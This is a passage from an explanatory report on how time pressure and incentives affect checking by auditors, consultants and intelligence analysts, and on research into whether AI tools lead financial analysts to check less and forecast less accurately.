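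Arnold and colleagues reproduce the results of a 1991 survey by McNair, in which 150 US audit staff reported what they had done to cope with time budgets.

| Behaviour | Share who admitted it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Underreporting hours | 62.7% | None |
| Accepting a weak explanation from the client | 60.0% | Counselling |
| Not researching a technical issue | 45.3% | Counselling |
| Not pursuing a questionable item | 43.3% | Counselling |
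| Reviewing documents superficially | 35.3% | Dismissal |
| Premature sign-off | 20.7% | Dismissal |

The pattern suggests that penalties work to some extent, though people may also be less willing to admit to an offence that could get them fired. Even so, one in five admitted to premature sign-off.

Other surveys give much higher rates. In Raghunathan (1991), *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, about 58% of the auditors had signed off a procedure prematurely at some point in their careers. A 1997 survey of 119 senior auditors found that 78% had done so at least once in the past year. These figures do not show what share of audit work is affected, because they include auditors who skipped only one of the many procedures they signed off. Raghunathan concluded that the practice was "not uncommon" but did not appear to be frequent.

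Willett and Page's *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices among newly-qualified UK Chartered Accountants* also found an appreciable amount of irregular auditing. Budget pressure was the most common reason, given by 60.5%, but 41.1% said the work was unimportant and 30.3% said it was boring. Longer budgets would not remove those last two reasons, or the deadline pressure that senior auditors in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure...* said they felt more often than budget pressure.

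More recent evidence is less alarming. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) surveyed 145 auditors at the UK's four largest firms for *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*. The auditors said they underreported hours and worked in their own time, but generally denied recording procedures they had not done. Their answers to a broader question about premature sign-off were mixed. The researchers arranged the survey through the firms, which may have made some respondents cautious, so it is hard to tell whether auditors now behave better or are just less willing to admit bad behaviour.

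An auditor who works unpaid in the evening completes the check, and the client benefits. But the hidden hours make the budget look realistic, so the firm may set an equally tight one the next year. Arnold and colleagues warn that this can eventually lead to more premature sign-off.

The auditors in the UK survey agreed that premature sign-off happens mainly in low-risk areas, so some of the skipped procedures may not have been worth the time. If so, the auditors who skipped them did not conclude too early. Recording the procedures as complete is still harmful, because a manager who sees that a procedure is complete has no reason to ask for it, and investors rely on an audit that is less thorough than its files record.

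### Fixed and hourly fees in consulting

A consulting firm that charges a fixed fee pays for each extra check out of its own profit. In the example, a fixed-fee consultant who bears a tenth of the cost of errors would make no checks, although the client would want three. If an AI tool shortens the project, the firm can keep the saved hours as profit rather than use them to check the answer.

Hourly fees can cause the opposite problem. After three clean checks, the client would want the consultant to stop, but a consultant who bills by the hour has a reason to make a fourth. A client may limit the total bill, which brings back some of the pressure of a fixed fee.

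Clients could correct for this if they could judge the work, but many hire consultants because they lack the knowledge to do it themselves. They cannot always judge the advice by its results either, because profits may rise or fall for unrelated reasons. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of consulting with an experiment in Indian textile plants. One group of plants received five months of free help from a consulting firm, while a comparison group received only a month's diagnosis. The full programme raised productivity by 17% in the first year. An ordinary client has no comparison group, so it could easily credit the advice for gains that had other causes.

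The experiment shows that consulting can be valuable, but it does not show how often consultants cut back on checks when time is short. This is harder to find out for consultants than for auditors, whose professional standards require them to record their procedures. The argument that fixed fees encourage consultants to stop early is therefore based mainly on their incentives and on what auditors do under similar pressure.

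### The daily brief and the long study

Intelligence analysts earn no commissions, but they compete for the attention of senior officials. Agencies produce both short daily items, including those in the President's Daily Brief, and studies that can take months. An analyst whose item reaches the president can see the next day that the work mattered. A long study may attract few readers, and it takes analysts away from the daily reports that managers need to fill.

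Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who studied the US agencies from the inside, conducted 489 interviews for *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). One analyst told him that the share of time available for long-term work had fallen from 60% to between 20% and 25% over about 15 years. Another complained that people confused writing with analysing. Remarks like these are recollections and cannot establish how the agencies as a whole divided their time. Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard also described a strong emphasis on current reporting in *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), a study for the research organisation RAND.

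Daily reporting can make weak evidence look stronger. The WMD Commission found that the daily briefs on Iraq's weapons were, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the October 2002 estimate. Their headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many separate reports when there were very few sources.

The agencies had years to examine whether Saddam had disarmed, so lack of time does not fully explain why they never did. Analysts who are rewarded for reporting what happened yesterday also have little reason to revisit an old assumption. If the assumption is wrong, soldiers and civilians who never saw the analysis may suffer for it, perhaps after its writer has moved to another job.

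### When the client should want a rougher answer

Delay can hurt the client more than an error would. Suppose that each hour the consultant spends checking delays a project and loses the client another three hours of work. The four-hour check then takes up 4 + 12 = 16 hours in total but is still worth only 15, so the client should want the answer without the check.

An intelligence analyst with a credible report of an attack planned for that evening should send a warning before learning everything about the source. An investor who must decide what to do with shares by the end of the day may get more from a rough forecast that afternoon than from an excellent one next week. In both cases the reader needs to know which checks the analyst skipped, because a rough answer that looks finished may lead them to take too much risk.

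An analyst can sometimes publish a quick answer and check it afterwards. This works well if the client can still change course and the analyst checks with an open mind. But evidence on anchoring and first impressions suggests that the published forecast will influence the check, and an employer who counts only new notes gives the analyst little reason to recheck old ones.

### Do reputation and review protect the client?

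An analyst's reputation appears to protect investors somewhat. *Analyst Reputation, Conflict of Interest, and Forecast Accuracy* (Fang and Yasuda, 2005) examined US forecasts from 1983 to 2002 and found that All-Star analysts were significantly more accurate than others. Analysts at the top investment banks were also more accurate in normal times, but became inaccurate when many companies were going public and the banks had the most fees to win. All-Stars remained accurate in those periods.

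Fang and Yasuda think that All-Stars were protecting their personal reputations. Investors may also vote for analysts who would have resisted the pressure anyway. Either way, clients' votes indirectly rewarded accurate analysts, even at a bank that ignored accuracy when it set pay. Groysberg and colleagues found that these votes, which closely track how investors share out their commissions, explained All-Stars' extra pay. A public record of forecasts therefore helps most when clients use it to decide whom to pay.

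Audit firms rely more on internal review and the threat of punishment. The survey figures show the limits of both, since auditors admitted to false sign-offs that could have got them dismissed, and a reviewer who trusts the file will not notice such sign-offs. Auditors also face legal liability. One senior auditor in the survey by Nehme and colleagues said staff know they are liable for what they document and generally check it properly, unless they are inexperienced or do not care about a career in audit. The exception for inexperience matters because junior staff do much of the detailed checking.

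There is better evidence for inspection from outside the firm. The US audit regulator inspects foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the regulator could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors do more when someone outside the firm might inspect their work.

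Consultants depend on repeat business and recommendations, but this protects clients only from errors they can recognise. US intelligence agencies have to review whether their analysis meets official standards, but an analyst can explain sources and uncertainty properly and still be wrong. Intelligence analysts also lack the public record that sell-side analysts have, because most of their judgements stay secret. Their readers usually have to decide how far to trust a report without knowing how often its author has been right.

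## When AI makes an answer cheap, does the saved time go into checking?

Suppose the consultant now starts from an AI draft that is wrong 10% of the time, where the consultant's own first answer was wrong 30% of the time. An error still costs the client 100 hours and the four-hour check still catches half of all errors, so the check is worth

0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 hours

to the client, but only half an hour to a consultant who bears a tenth of the loss. The client wants the check and the consultant skips it. To make it worth the consultant's while, the consultant would have to bear 80% of the loss, compared with 27% before. The client now wants fewer checks too. Once the first has found nothing, a second is worth about 2.6 hours, so the right number has fallen from three to one.

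If the draft is wrong only 5% of the time, even the first check is worth only two and a half hours, so skipping it is also the right choice for the client. An analyst who checks less when using a good AI system has not necessarily become careless.

AI can also speed up the checking, for instance by finding the passage in a filing that a figure came from. If a check takes one hour instead of four, the client once more wants it done, even at an error rate of 5%, and wants a second check too. The consultant still has no reason to do even the first check, because it would gain them a quarter of an hour, less than the hour it takes.

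### What a check costs in lost output

AI usually saves much more time in producing an answer than in checking whether it is right. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together a broad overview of some research in minutes, but whether the overview is worth anything depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. A reader can trace the overview's figures to their sources fairly quickly. It takes longer to notice that an important study is missing, because nothing in the text indicates the omission.

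When AI speeds up writing, analysts give up more output by checking their work. Suppose a consultant used to spend 36 hours writing a report and four hours checking it, finishing one checked report a week. Dropping the check would have raised output by 11%. If AI cuts the writing to four hours and the check still takes four, the consultant can produce five checked reports a week or ten unchecked ones, so dropping the check now doubles output.

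Skipping the checks also quadruples the errors. If 10% of drafts are wrong, ten unchecked reports a week include one wrong report on average, while five checked reports a week include one every four weeks. Clients might still prefer the ten if they have a good use for the extra five. But if they only want one report a week, the consultant has 32 spare hours and can check it without giving up anything. Whether saved time goes into checking therefore depends a great deal on what else people want from the analyst.

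### Less effort when the AI's estimate is confident

Economists call it *effort crowd-out* when people do less of their own work because a machine's answer has reduced what that work can add. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied it among recruiters in his 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, before AI chat assistants came into wide use. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Effort fell so much that people made better decisions with the less precise AI.

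A better AI system can leave an employer worse off even if every recruiter behaves sensibly. Recruiters stop reading when another minute is no longer worth it to them, but the employer, who has to live with a bad hire, would like them to go on. With a better AI system, recruiters stop sooner, and the employer can lose more from the reduced effort than it gains from the better advice.

Agarwal and colleagues found a weaker effect in their own experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults from an online panel each judged whether 30 statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, they saw a link to a Google search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated and told participants so. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and greater accuracy raised the chance of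 winning another $20.

The researchers measured effort by the time participants spent on a statement, whether they clicked the search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. Participants spent about 40% less time when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This is a reasonable way to divide their time, because checking is more useful when the AI's answer is uncertain.

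For comparison, a second round in September 2024 included some statements without an AI estimate. Seeing the estimate reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 seconds to 44.6, or by about 8%. Participants used an outside source for 63% of statements with an estimate, compared with 69% of those without one, and clicked the link for 37%, compared with 42%.

Participants did not spend the time they saved on the harder statements. They spent seven seconds less on statements that the AI rated as more than 75% likely to be true. On statements it rated between 25% and 75%, where their own research would have helped most, they spent about one second less, a difference that could be due to chance, and used outside sources slightly less often. They could have earned more by looking harder at these statements, but they seem to have preferred to finish sooner.

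Accuracy still rose from 68.9% without the AI's estimate to 72.3% with it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that participants' reduced effort did little to worsen the information they found for themselves, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false. For those statements, the chance that participants' own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. Participants would have been slightly more accurate, at 73.3%, if they had followed the AI every time.

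The most accurate arrangement in the experiment let the AI decide the statements it could estimate with high confidence and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. It got 74.9% right and used an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, less than half as much as when people judged everything. Accuracy was higher even though people did less checking, because they spent their time on the statements where it could help.

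Newer models leave even less for people to add. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on 5,000 of the statements, it got 86.4% right by itself. They predict that handing people the most doubtful 14% of statements would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point, assuming that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. In a sample of 20 of the model's apparent mistakes, the researchers traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

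An analyst would find it harder to check so selectively. The participants had a reliable probability for every statement, while an analyst who asks for a 20-page draft usually gets 20 pages that all look equally sound. Suppose half of the consultant's drafts each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half a 19% chance, which still averages 10%. A check is worth half an hour to the client on each of the safer drafts and nine and a half hours on each of the riskier ones. A consultant who could tell them apart should check only the riskier drafts, which would save the client half the cost of checking and still catch nearly all of the errors that checking can catch. A consultant who can't tell them apart has to check every draft or guess which ones to check.

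The experiment was also very different from analysts' work in other ways. The participants were members of the public, and a web search could often confirm or refute a statement in under a minute. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when an AI gives them a confident answer, but the size of the effect could be quite different for an auditor or an intelligence analyst.

### Overestimating the time saved

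An analyst can only put saved time into checking if the AI has actually saved time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people to test whether they could tell if it had. The tasks had easy and difficult versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and all took less than five minutes without help.

In one experiment, some participants predicted how long a set of tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, while others did the tasks either with or without it. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. The actual difference was 7.5 seconds, small enough that it could be chance. The group predicted the times without AI quite accurately, but expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds when it took 86.

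The chatbot made people slower on the easy versions, which took 70 seconds with it and 60 without. People spent more time writing their requests than reading the replies, although many pasted in the instructions. They also overestimated how much mental effort the chatbot would save.

Experience with AI did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe it was faster.

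The results provide little evidence about large tasks. A coding agent that writes a day's worth of analysis in 20 minutes clearly saves a lot of time. But analysts also do many small tasks, such as looking up a figure or rewording a sentence, and the time savings on these may be mostly imaginary.

The illusion could do more damage if managers share it. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 36 hours of writing and a four-hour check, and a manager who believes AI will save 20 hours allows only 20 for the project. If AI really saves 16, the writing alone takes all 20 hours, and the analyst has to drop the check, work late, or ask for an extension. The client will see a late report but not a missing check, so the analyst has an obvious reason to drop the check. The experiments did not test this, because they covered individual tasks and not deadlines.

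### Where the saved hours go

In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, its own engineers and researchers reported spending slightly less time on each type of task and producing considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. So they were already using most of the productivity gain to do more.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has gone much further with AI. By August 2026, Claude agents were logging six hours of work for every hour employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted the tools, and human attention became the main limit on what the agents could do. Even outside technical departments, employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

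Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department. At 250 words a minute, a person would need this long to read a week of agent output:

| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Finance and accounting is the closest of these to analysts' work, and its 43 hours of reading comes to about 645,000 words. No one needs to read all of it, since much of what an agent writes is probably intermediate work. But the 43 hours covers only reading, and comparing figures with their sources would take more time. Staff have to choose what to look at, and these figures do not measure how well they choose.

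Employees do spend some of their time supervising agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Managing includes checking of a sort, because some employees set one agent to review another's work, but also writing instructions and working out which agent needs an answer first. Agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. The median employee's time in meetings rose by 20%, partly because the company had grown. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

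There is some evidence that the quality of the work did not fall under that sort of pressure. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers later deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code. It cautions that the timing of adoption was not random.

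The comparison is reassuring about the average piece of code. But if the amount of code rises several times over and the rate of faults stays the same, the number of faults rises just as much. Deletions also reveal only the faults that someone noticed. Finance staff may not have done as well as programmers, who can run automated tests that expose many mistakes within minutes, while an analyst with a bad forecast may wait months for the company's results.

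Anthropic sells the agents it is describing, and an AI company is not a typical workplace. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. The amount of unread output is not especially flattering for Anthropic to publish, though it fits the company's message that its agents can do an enormous amount of work.

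Other companies also seem to use most of the gain to produce more. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including hedge funds, law firms and manufacturers. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that about 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding the hours AI saved them because they wanted to use the time to walk their dogs.

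Companies can raise output without doing shallower work. Faisal reports that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended a company's existing work, while the rest improved its products and services or created new ones. Some companies moved employees to tasks that had become bottlenecks, including code review and strategic decisions. This is the clearest case in these accounts of saved time going into checking, but the interviews cannot show how common it is.

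Some people also passed the checking on to someone else. A few enthusiastic users sent their IT department seven-page instructions written by Claude, and others used it to email the whole company. Huxiu estimates that such a message takes seconds to send but takes a colleague more than ten minutes to understand. The company may therefore lose more time than the sender saves, especially if the message goes to 50 people.

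In a case closer to analysts' work, a chief investment officer discovered that some AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. The check took the time of a senior and presumably highly paid person. Without it, the company might have invested based on the forecasts.

### A theory of time pressure and accountability

In the *Academy of Management Review*, a journal for theory, Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack propose a theory of when people use AI in place of their own judgement. They focus on *phronesis*, the practical wisdom that managers acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with other people.

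University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theory of how using AI can weaken or strengthen managers' judgement. In *epistemic de-skilling*, a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut, asks fewer questions, consults fewer people, and gradually loses the ability to do without it. In *epistemic up-skilling*, a manager who will have to justify the decision uses AI to challenge assumptions and explore alternatives. When the AI cannot properly explain an answer, this manager has to work out the missing reasoning, and gets better at judging such cases.

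For analysts, the theory implies that the same tool could make one person more thorough and another less so, depending on the deadline and on who will ask questions afterwards. Kruglanski and Freund found much the same without AI, in experiments where people judged job candidates. Those results give the theory some indirect support, but it still needs to be tested on people who use AI at work.

Many analysts face both conditions at once. A sell-side analyst, for example, has to publish within a day and later defend the forecast to clients. The theory is less helpful for predicting which condition has the stronger effect. The second route also depends on the manager noticing that an explanation is inadequate. Koch argued that a fluent explanation can feel like understanding. When it does, the manager may miss the gap that is supposed to prompt more thought.

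### Could cheaper analysis buy more depth?

Optimists can reply that people often buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, and that thorough analysis should be no exception. A fund that could once examine only two explanations for a fall in sales can now examine ten. In the example, a one-hour check on a draft that is wrong 10% of the time is worth five hours to the client, so the client should be happy to pay for that check and two more after it.

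Clients have reason to pay for checking only if they can tell whether it was done. A client who receives two equally polished reports, and can't tell which one the consultant checked, has no reason to pay extra for either. A contract could require a record of each check, but that record may be false, as it was when the auditors signed off procedures they had not completed. Clients with a long run of past results are better placed because they can pay for accuracy directly.

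Competition can either discourage or encourage checking. Before AI, a rival that skipped the four-hour check saved a tenth of the 40 hours and could charge about 10% less. When AI cuts the writing to four hours, skipping the check halves the work, so the rival can charge half the price. If clients cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, a careful firm will find it much harder to compete than before. If they can, competition helps the careful firm, because every rival can now produce a decent draft and reliability is one of the few things left to compete on.

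Firms also need people who can check the work. Huxiu reports that two-thirds of the companies in the November interviews had reduced hiring because of AI, so some of the saved hours didn't give anyone more time. At Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9%. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of experienced engineers, and analysts learn their trade in a similar way. Some law firms have responded by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together. This takes senior lawyers' time, but the junior lawyers learn to recognise a bad draft.

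AI systems can do some of the checking, which eases the shortage. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewing system makes different mistakes from the one that wrote the draft. Suppose a draft is wrong 10% of the time and a review takes the consultant an hour to run. If the review catches half of the errors, it is worth five hours to the client. If the reviewing system makes most of the same mistakes and catches only a tenth of the errors, the review is worth only the hour it takes.

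These conditions are more likely to hold at some firms than at others. A fund that employs its own analysts bears the losses from their mistakes, can see how they work, and gains nothing from a report that only looks thorough. It has good reason to spend some of the saved time on checks, unless it judges its analysts by the number of reports they write. A brokerage that pays its analysts for winning client votes and banking business, and hardly at all for accuracy, has more reason to use the time to publish extra notes. A consulting firm on a fixed fee can increase its profit by spending fewer hours on each project, unless its clients learn to ask what it checked.

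## What happened to stock analysts' reports and forecasts when they got AI tools?

Researchers can measure how AI affected the accuracy of sell-side analysts' forecasts by comparing the forecasts with the earnings companies later report. The most detailed study concerns FactSet, a company that sells financial data to brokerages and investors. On 14 December 2023, FactSet launched Mercury, an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language, draws charts from FactSet's databases and assembles presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra for it.

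Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, collected US research reports from January 2022 to October 2024 and matched them to earnings forecasts. They counted a report once for each company it covered, which gave them 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. They could not see who had used Mercury, so they recorded whether each report cited FactSet as a data source.

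An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students checked its work on 198 passages. Even on a strict reading of their answers, the model had missed or misidentified only about 3% of sources, 11% of topics and 9% of methods.

### Comparing two changes

Xue and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured how FactSet reports and other reports each changed after the launch, then subtracted one change from the other. Comparing the two groups only in 2024 would have been misleading, because analysts who cited FactSet already had shorter careers and more often worked at smaller brokerages. Comparing only FactSet reports before and after the launch would not have worked either, since 2024 may have been an easier or harder year to forecast.

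Suppose the average error in FactSet reports rises from 20 cents a share to 22 after the launch, while the average error in other reports falls from 18 cents to 17. Judging by the other reports, the error in FactSet reports would probably have fallen by one cent without Mercury. It rose by two cents instead, so the estimated effect is an extra error of three cents a share.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Xue and colleagues adjusted for the date of the report, for what was happening at each company and brokerage that year, and for lasting differences between analysts. They also checked whether the groups were already drifting apart before the launch. The gap in accuracy hardly moved in any quarter of 2023, then widened in early 2024 and stayed wide until the data ended in October.

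### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

After the launch, FactSet reports used 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more methods, relative to the change in other reports. The increase in sources was about five per report, compared with an earlier average of 19. The reports also got longer. Among reports of similar length, the increase was only about 2.3 sources, so more than half of the overall increase came from analysts writing more.

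Analysts also published faster. The share of FactSet reports that came out within three days of an earnings announcement rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to other reports, from a base of roughly 30%.

The analysts' forecasts became less accurate. Xue and colleagues scored each forecast by subtracting the analyst's error from the median error of everyone who had forecast the same company in the previous 90 days. They then divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors were spread. Scores for FactSet forecasts fell by 0.157 standard deviations. For a company with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, that is about 1.6 cents a share.

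An investor would barely notice a loss of 1.6 cents on a single forecast of $2.40, but it equals about a third of the average forecast's lead in the sample. That lead was a score of only 0.435, partly because a newer forecast can draw on newer information. Xue and colleagues consider the loss similar in size to the effect of decision fatigue.

Investors also traded less on the reports. Around a report's release, trading above the company's usual level fell by 21% of its average.

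The loss of accuracy is sturdier than the other two changes in quality. When Xue and colleagues adjusted for everything particular to a company, analyst or brokerage in a given month, the gains in speed and the fall in trading disappeared, but the loss of accuracy remained. Its size depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.157 |
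| Adjusting by month instead of by year | −0.184 |
| Reweighting the other reports to resemble FactSet reports | −0.201 |
| Adjusting for each analyst's record with each company | −0.097 |
| Classing analysts, not reports, as FactSet users | −0.100 |
| Classing whole brokerages as FactSet users | −0.074 |

All six estimates are negative, though the fourth and sixth are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Accuracy also fell on three other measures.

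Analysts became more thorough, measured by the number of sources and methods they used, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate. This resembles the experiment in which racing handicappers did no better when given 35 extra facts about each horse, although the analysts did worse.

### Busy analysts lost the most

Xue and colleagues think AI gave the analysts more material than they could verify and turn into one number. If so, the problem should be worst for analysts with the least time for each company, so the researchers split the sample in three ways.

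| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier load | Change in accuracy, lighter load |
|---|---|---|
| Companies followed | −0.174 (many) | +0.044 (few) |
| Team size | −0.191 (small) | −0.020 (large) |
| Forecasts revised that day | −0.205 (two or more) | −0.066 (one) |

The pattern is the same in each comparison, and none of the losses in the right-hand column is clearly different from zero. But the evidence that the two groups differ is strong only for the number of companies followed. For team size and busy days, the difference does not pass the usual 5% test, even in the lenient version Xue and colleagues used, which looks for a difference in only one direction.

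They also suggest that the extra material was harder to interpret because it pointed in different directions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each item in a report as a sign of higher earnings, lower earnings or neither. After the launch the labels in FactSet reports disagreed slightly more, and reports with more disagreement had less accurate forecasts. The two effects are too small to explain much, however. Disagreement rose by 0.016 on the researchers' scale, and each full point of disagreement went with a loss of 0.256 in accuracy, so the increase accounts for a loss of

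0.016 × 0.256 = 0.004

out of 0.157, or less than 3%. The labels are a crude measure, and a better one might explain more. As things stand, workload is the more convincing part of the account.

### Could a machine use the same material?

The forecasts might also have got worse because Mercury supplied worse information, such as errors or irrelevant facts that would mislead anyone. To test this, Xue and colleagues gave the information to a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups using simple questions, such as whether last year's earnings were above $2 a share, and predicts that a company will have the earnings typical of its group.

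The model received 66 measures for each forecast. Most were counts of the positive, negative and neutral signals in the report, and the rest described the company's history and other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the data, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. They kept all reports on a company in a given year on the same side of the split so that the training data would not contain the answers to the test cases.

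The model's typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts'. After the launch, the model's accuracy on FactSet reports did not fall, while the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 in the same tests. The model was also no less accurate on reports by busy analysts. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was still good but people had trouble using it.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers split the data at random, so the model could learn from 2024 results when predicting 2022 earnings, an advantage no analyst had. They acknowledge this and say they could not avoid it. The second problem seems more serious for this kind of comparison. Two of the model's inputs were the mean and median of other analysts' recent forecasts, which are good predictions by themselves. A model that relied mainly on those two numbers would do equally well whether the analyst's report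 was excellent or full of mistakes.

Xue and colleagues avoided this second problem with a more direct test. They checked whether the positive and negative signals in a report still predicted the company's later earnings, and found no sign that the signals had become less predictive in FactSet reports. But the estimates are imprecise, so the test could have missed a fairly large decline.

### Did analysts rush out unchecked work?

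Xue and colleagues found no larger loss of accuracy in reports published within three days of an earnings announcement than in later ones. If the loss had come from analysts using AI to publish quickly and skipping the review, it should have been greatest in the reports that came out soonest.

This counts against the simplest explanation based on haste, but it does not show that analysts reviewed their work, because the researchers measured the time since the company's announcement, not the time analysts spent on the report. An analyst could publish three weeks after the announcement but spend only ten minutes checking what the AI supplied. The heavier losses among busy analysts are equally consistent with too little checking and too much information. The two may be hard to separate, because someone who follows 30 companies has little time to verify anything.

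The study therefore does not show that analysts relied too much on Mercury. To show that, a researcher would need to see what Mercury produced and what the analysts did with it.

### FactSet citations as a stand-in for AI use

An analyst can cite FactSet for a share price without using its AI, and an analyst who cites Bloomberg may have written the whole report with ChatGPT. Misclassifying reports in either way would usually make the estimated effect of AI too small. Something other than AI could also explain the results, because the share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, from 25% to nearly 50%, and the reports that began citing it may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

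Xue and colleagues looked for traces of AI in the writing. After the launch, a commercial AI detector flagged FactSet reports more often, and the reports' sentences became more uniform, as machine-written text tends to be. Both results fall just short of the usual standard of evidence, and a third test found nothing. The researchers also mention that FactSet's preview programme for AI products had reached just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year, including some investors and wealth managers, so many of the analysts who cited FactSet may have made little use of its AI.

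A general improvement in data services is a less likely explanation. Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison with Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ in place of FactSet, and found no loss of accuracy and no increase in sources.

The sample is also narrow. Two large brokerages, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, produced about 60% of the reports, and the study covers only about the first ten months after the launch. AI systems have improved a lot since October 2024.

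In a December 2025 draft of the paper, Xue and colleagues reported 40% more sources, 34% broader topic coverage and 25% more methods, along with a 59% rise in forecast errors. The 59% figure still circulates, but the September 2026 version replaces it with the loss of 0.157 standard deviations. The direction of the results did not change between versions, but their size changed a lot, which is a reason to treat the current estimates as approximate too.

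### Studies that found gains

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT without warning over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used it to test what happens when analysts lose an AI tool. They compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use ChatGPT.

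The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts with a technical background and those whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

The comparison is good because neither the analysts nor their employers chose the timing, and both groups were forecasting the same companies. Its main weakness is that it measures the effect of suddenly losing a tool. Someone who has built a routine around ChatGPT may do worse in the first month without it than if they had never used it, so the drop in performance may overstate how much the tool had helped. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the researchers' 2023 draft, notes that some people could have evaded the ban by disguising their location, which would make the measured effect too small.

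Two studies of US brokerages also found gains. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts at brokerages that had adopted more AI made more accurate forecasts, especially if they had little experience with the company they were covering. AI seemed to reduce decision fatigue and excessive optimism, and investors learned more from these analysts' revisions.

In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that analysts at banks that invested in AI responded faster to annual reports and issued better and bolder forecasts. The improvement was greater where private information mattered more and was easier to get. These analysts also took part in more earnings calls and began covering new companies and industries, which suggests that they spent some of the time they saved gathering information. This is the best evidence so far that AI can lead analysts to do more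 of the work that computers cannot do.

The gains may be modest. In an earlier draft, Shanthikumar and Yoo measured a brokerage's investment in AI by the AI specialists it had hired, and linked an increase of one standard deviation to a 2.3% improvement in the accuracy of share-price forecasts. But brokerages that hire such specialists may also have more money, better data and better analysts, which could explain the improvement. The researchers' account of how analysts spent the time makes a real effect more plausible, but a ban imposed from outside provides stronger evidence of cause.

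### Can both sets of results be right?

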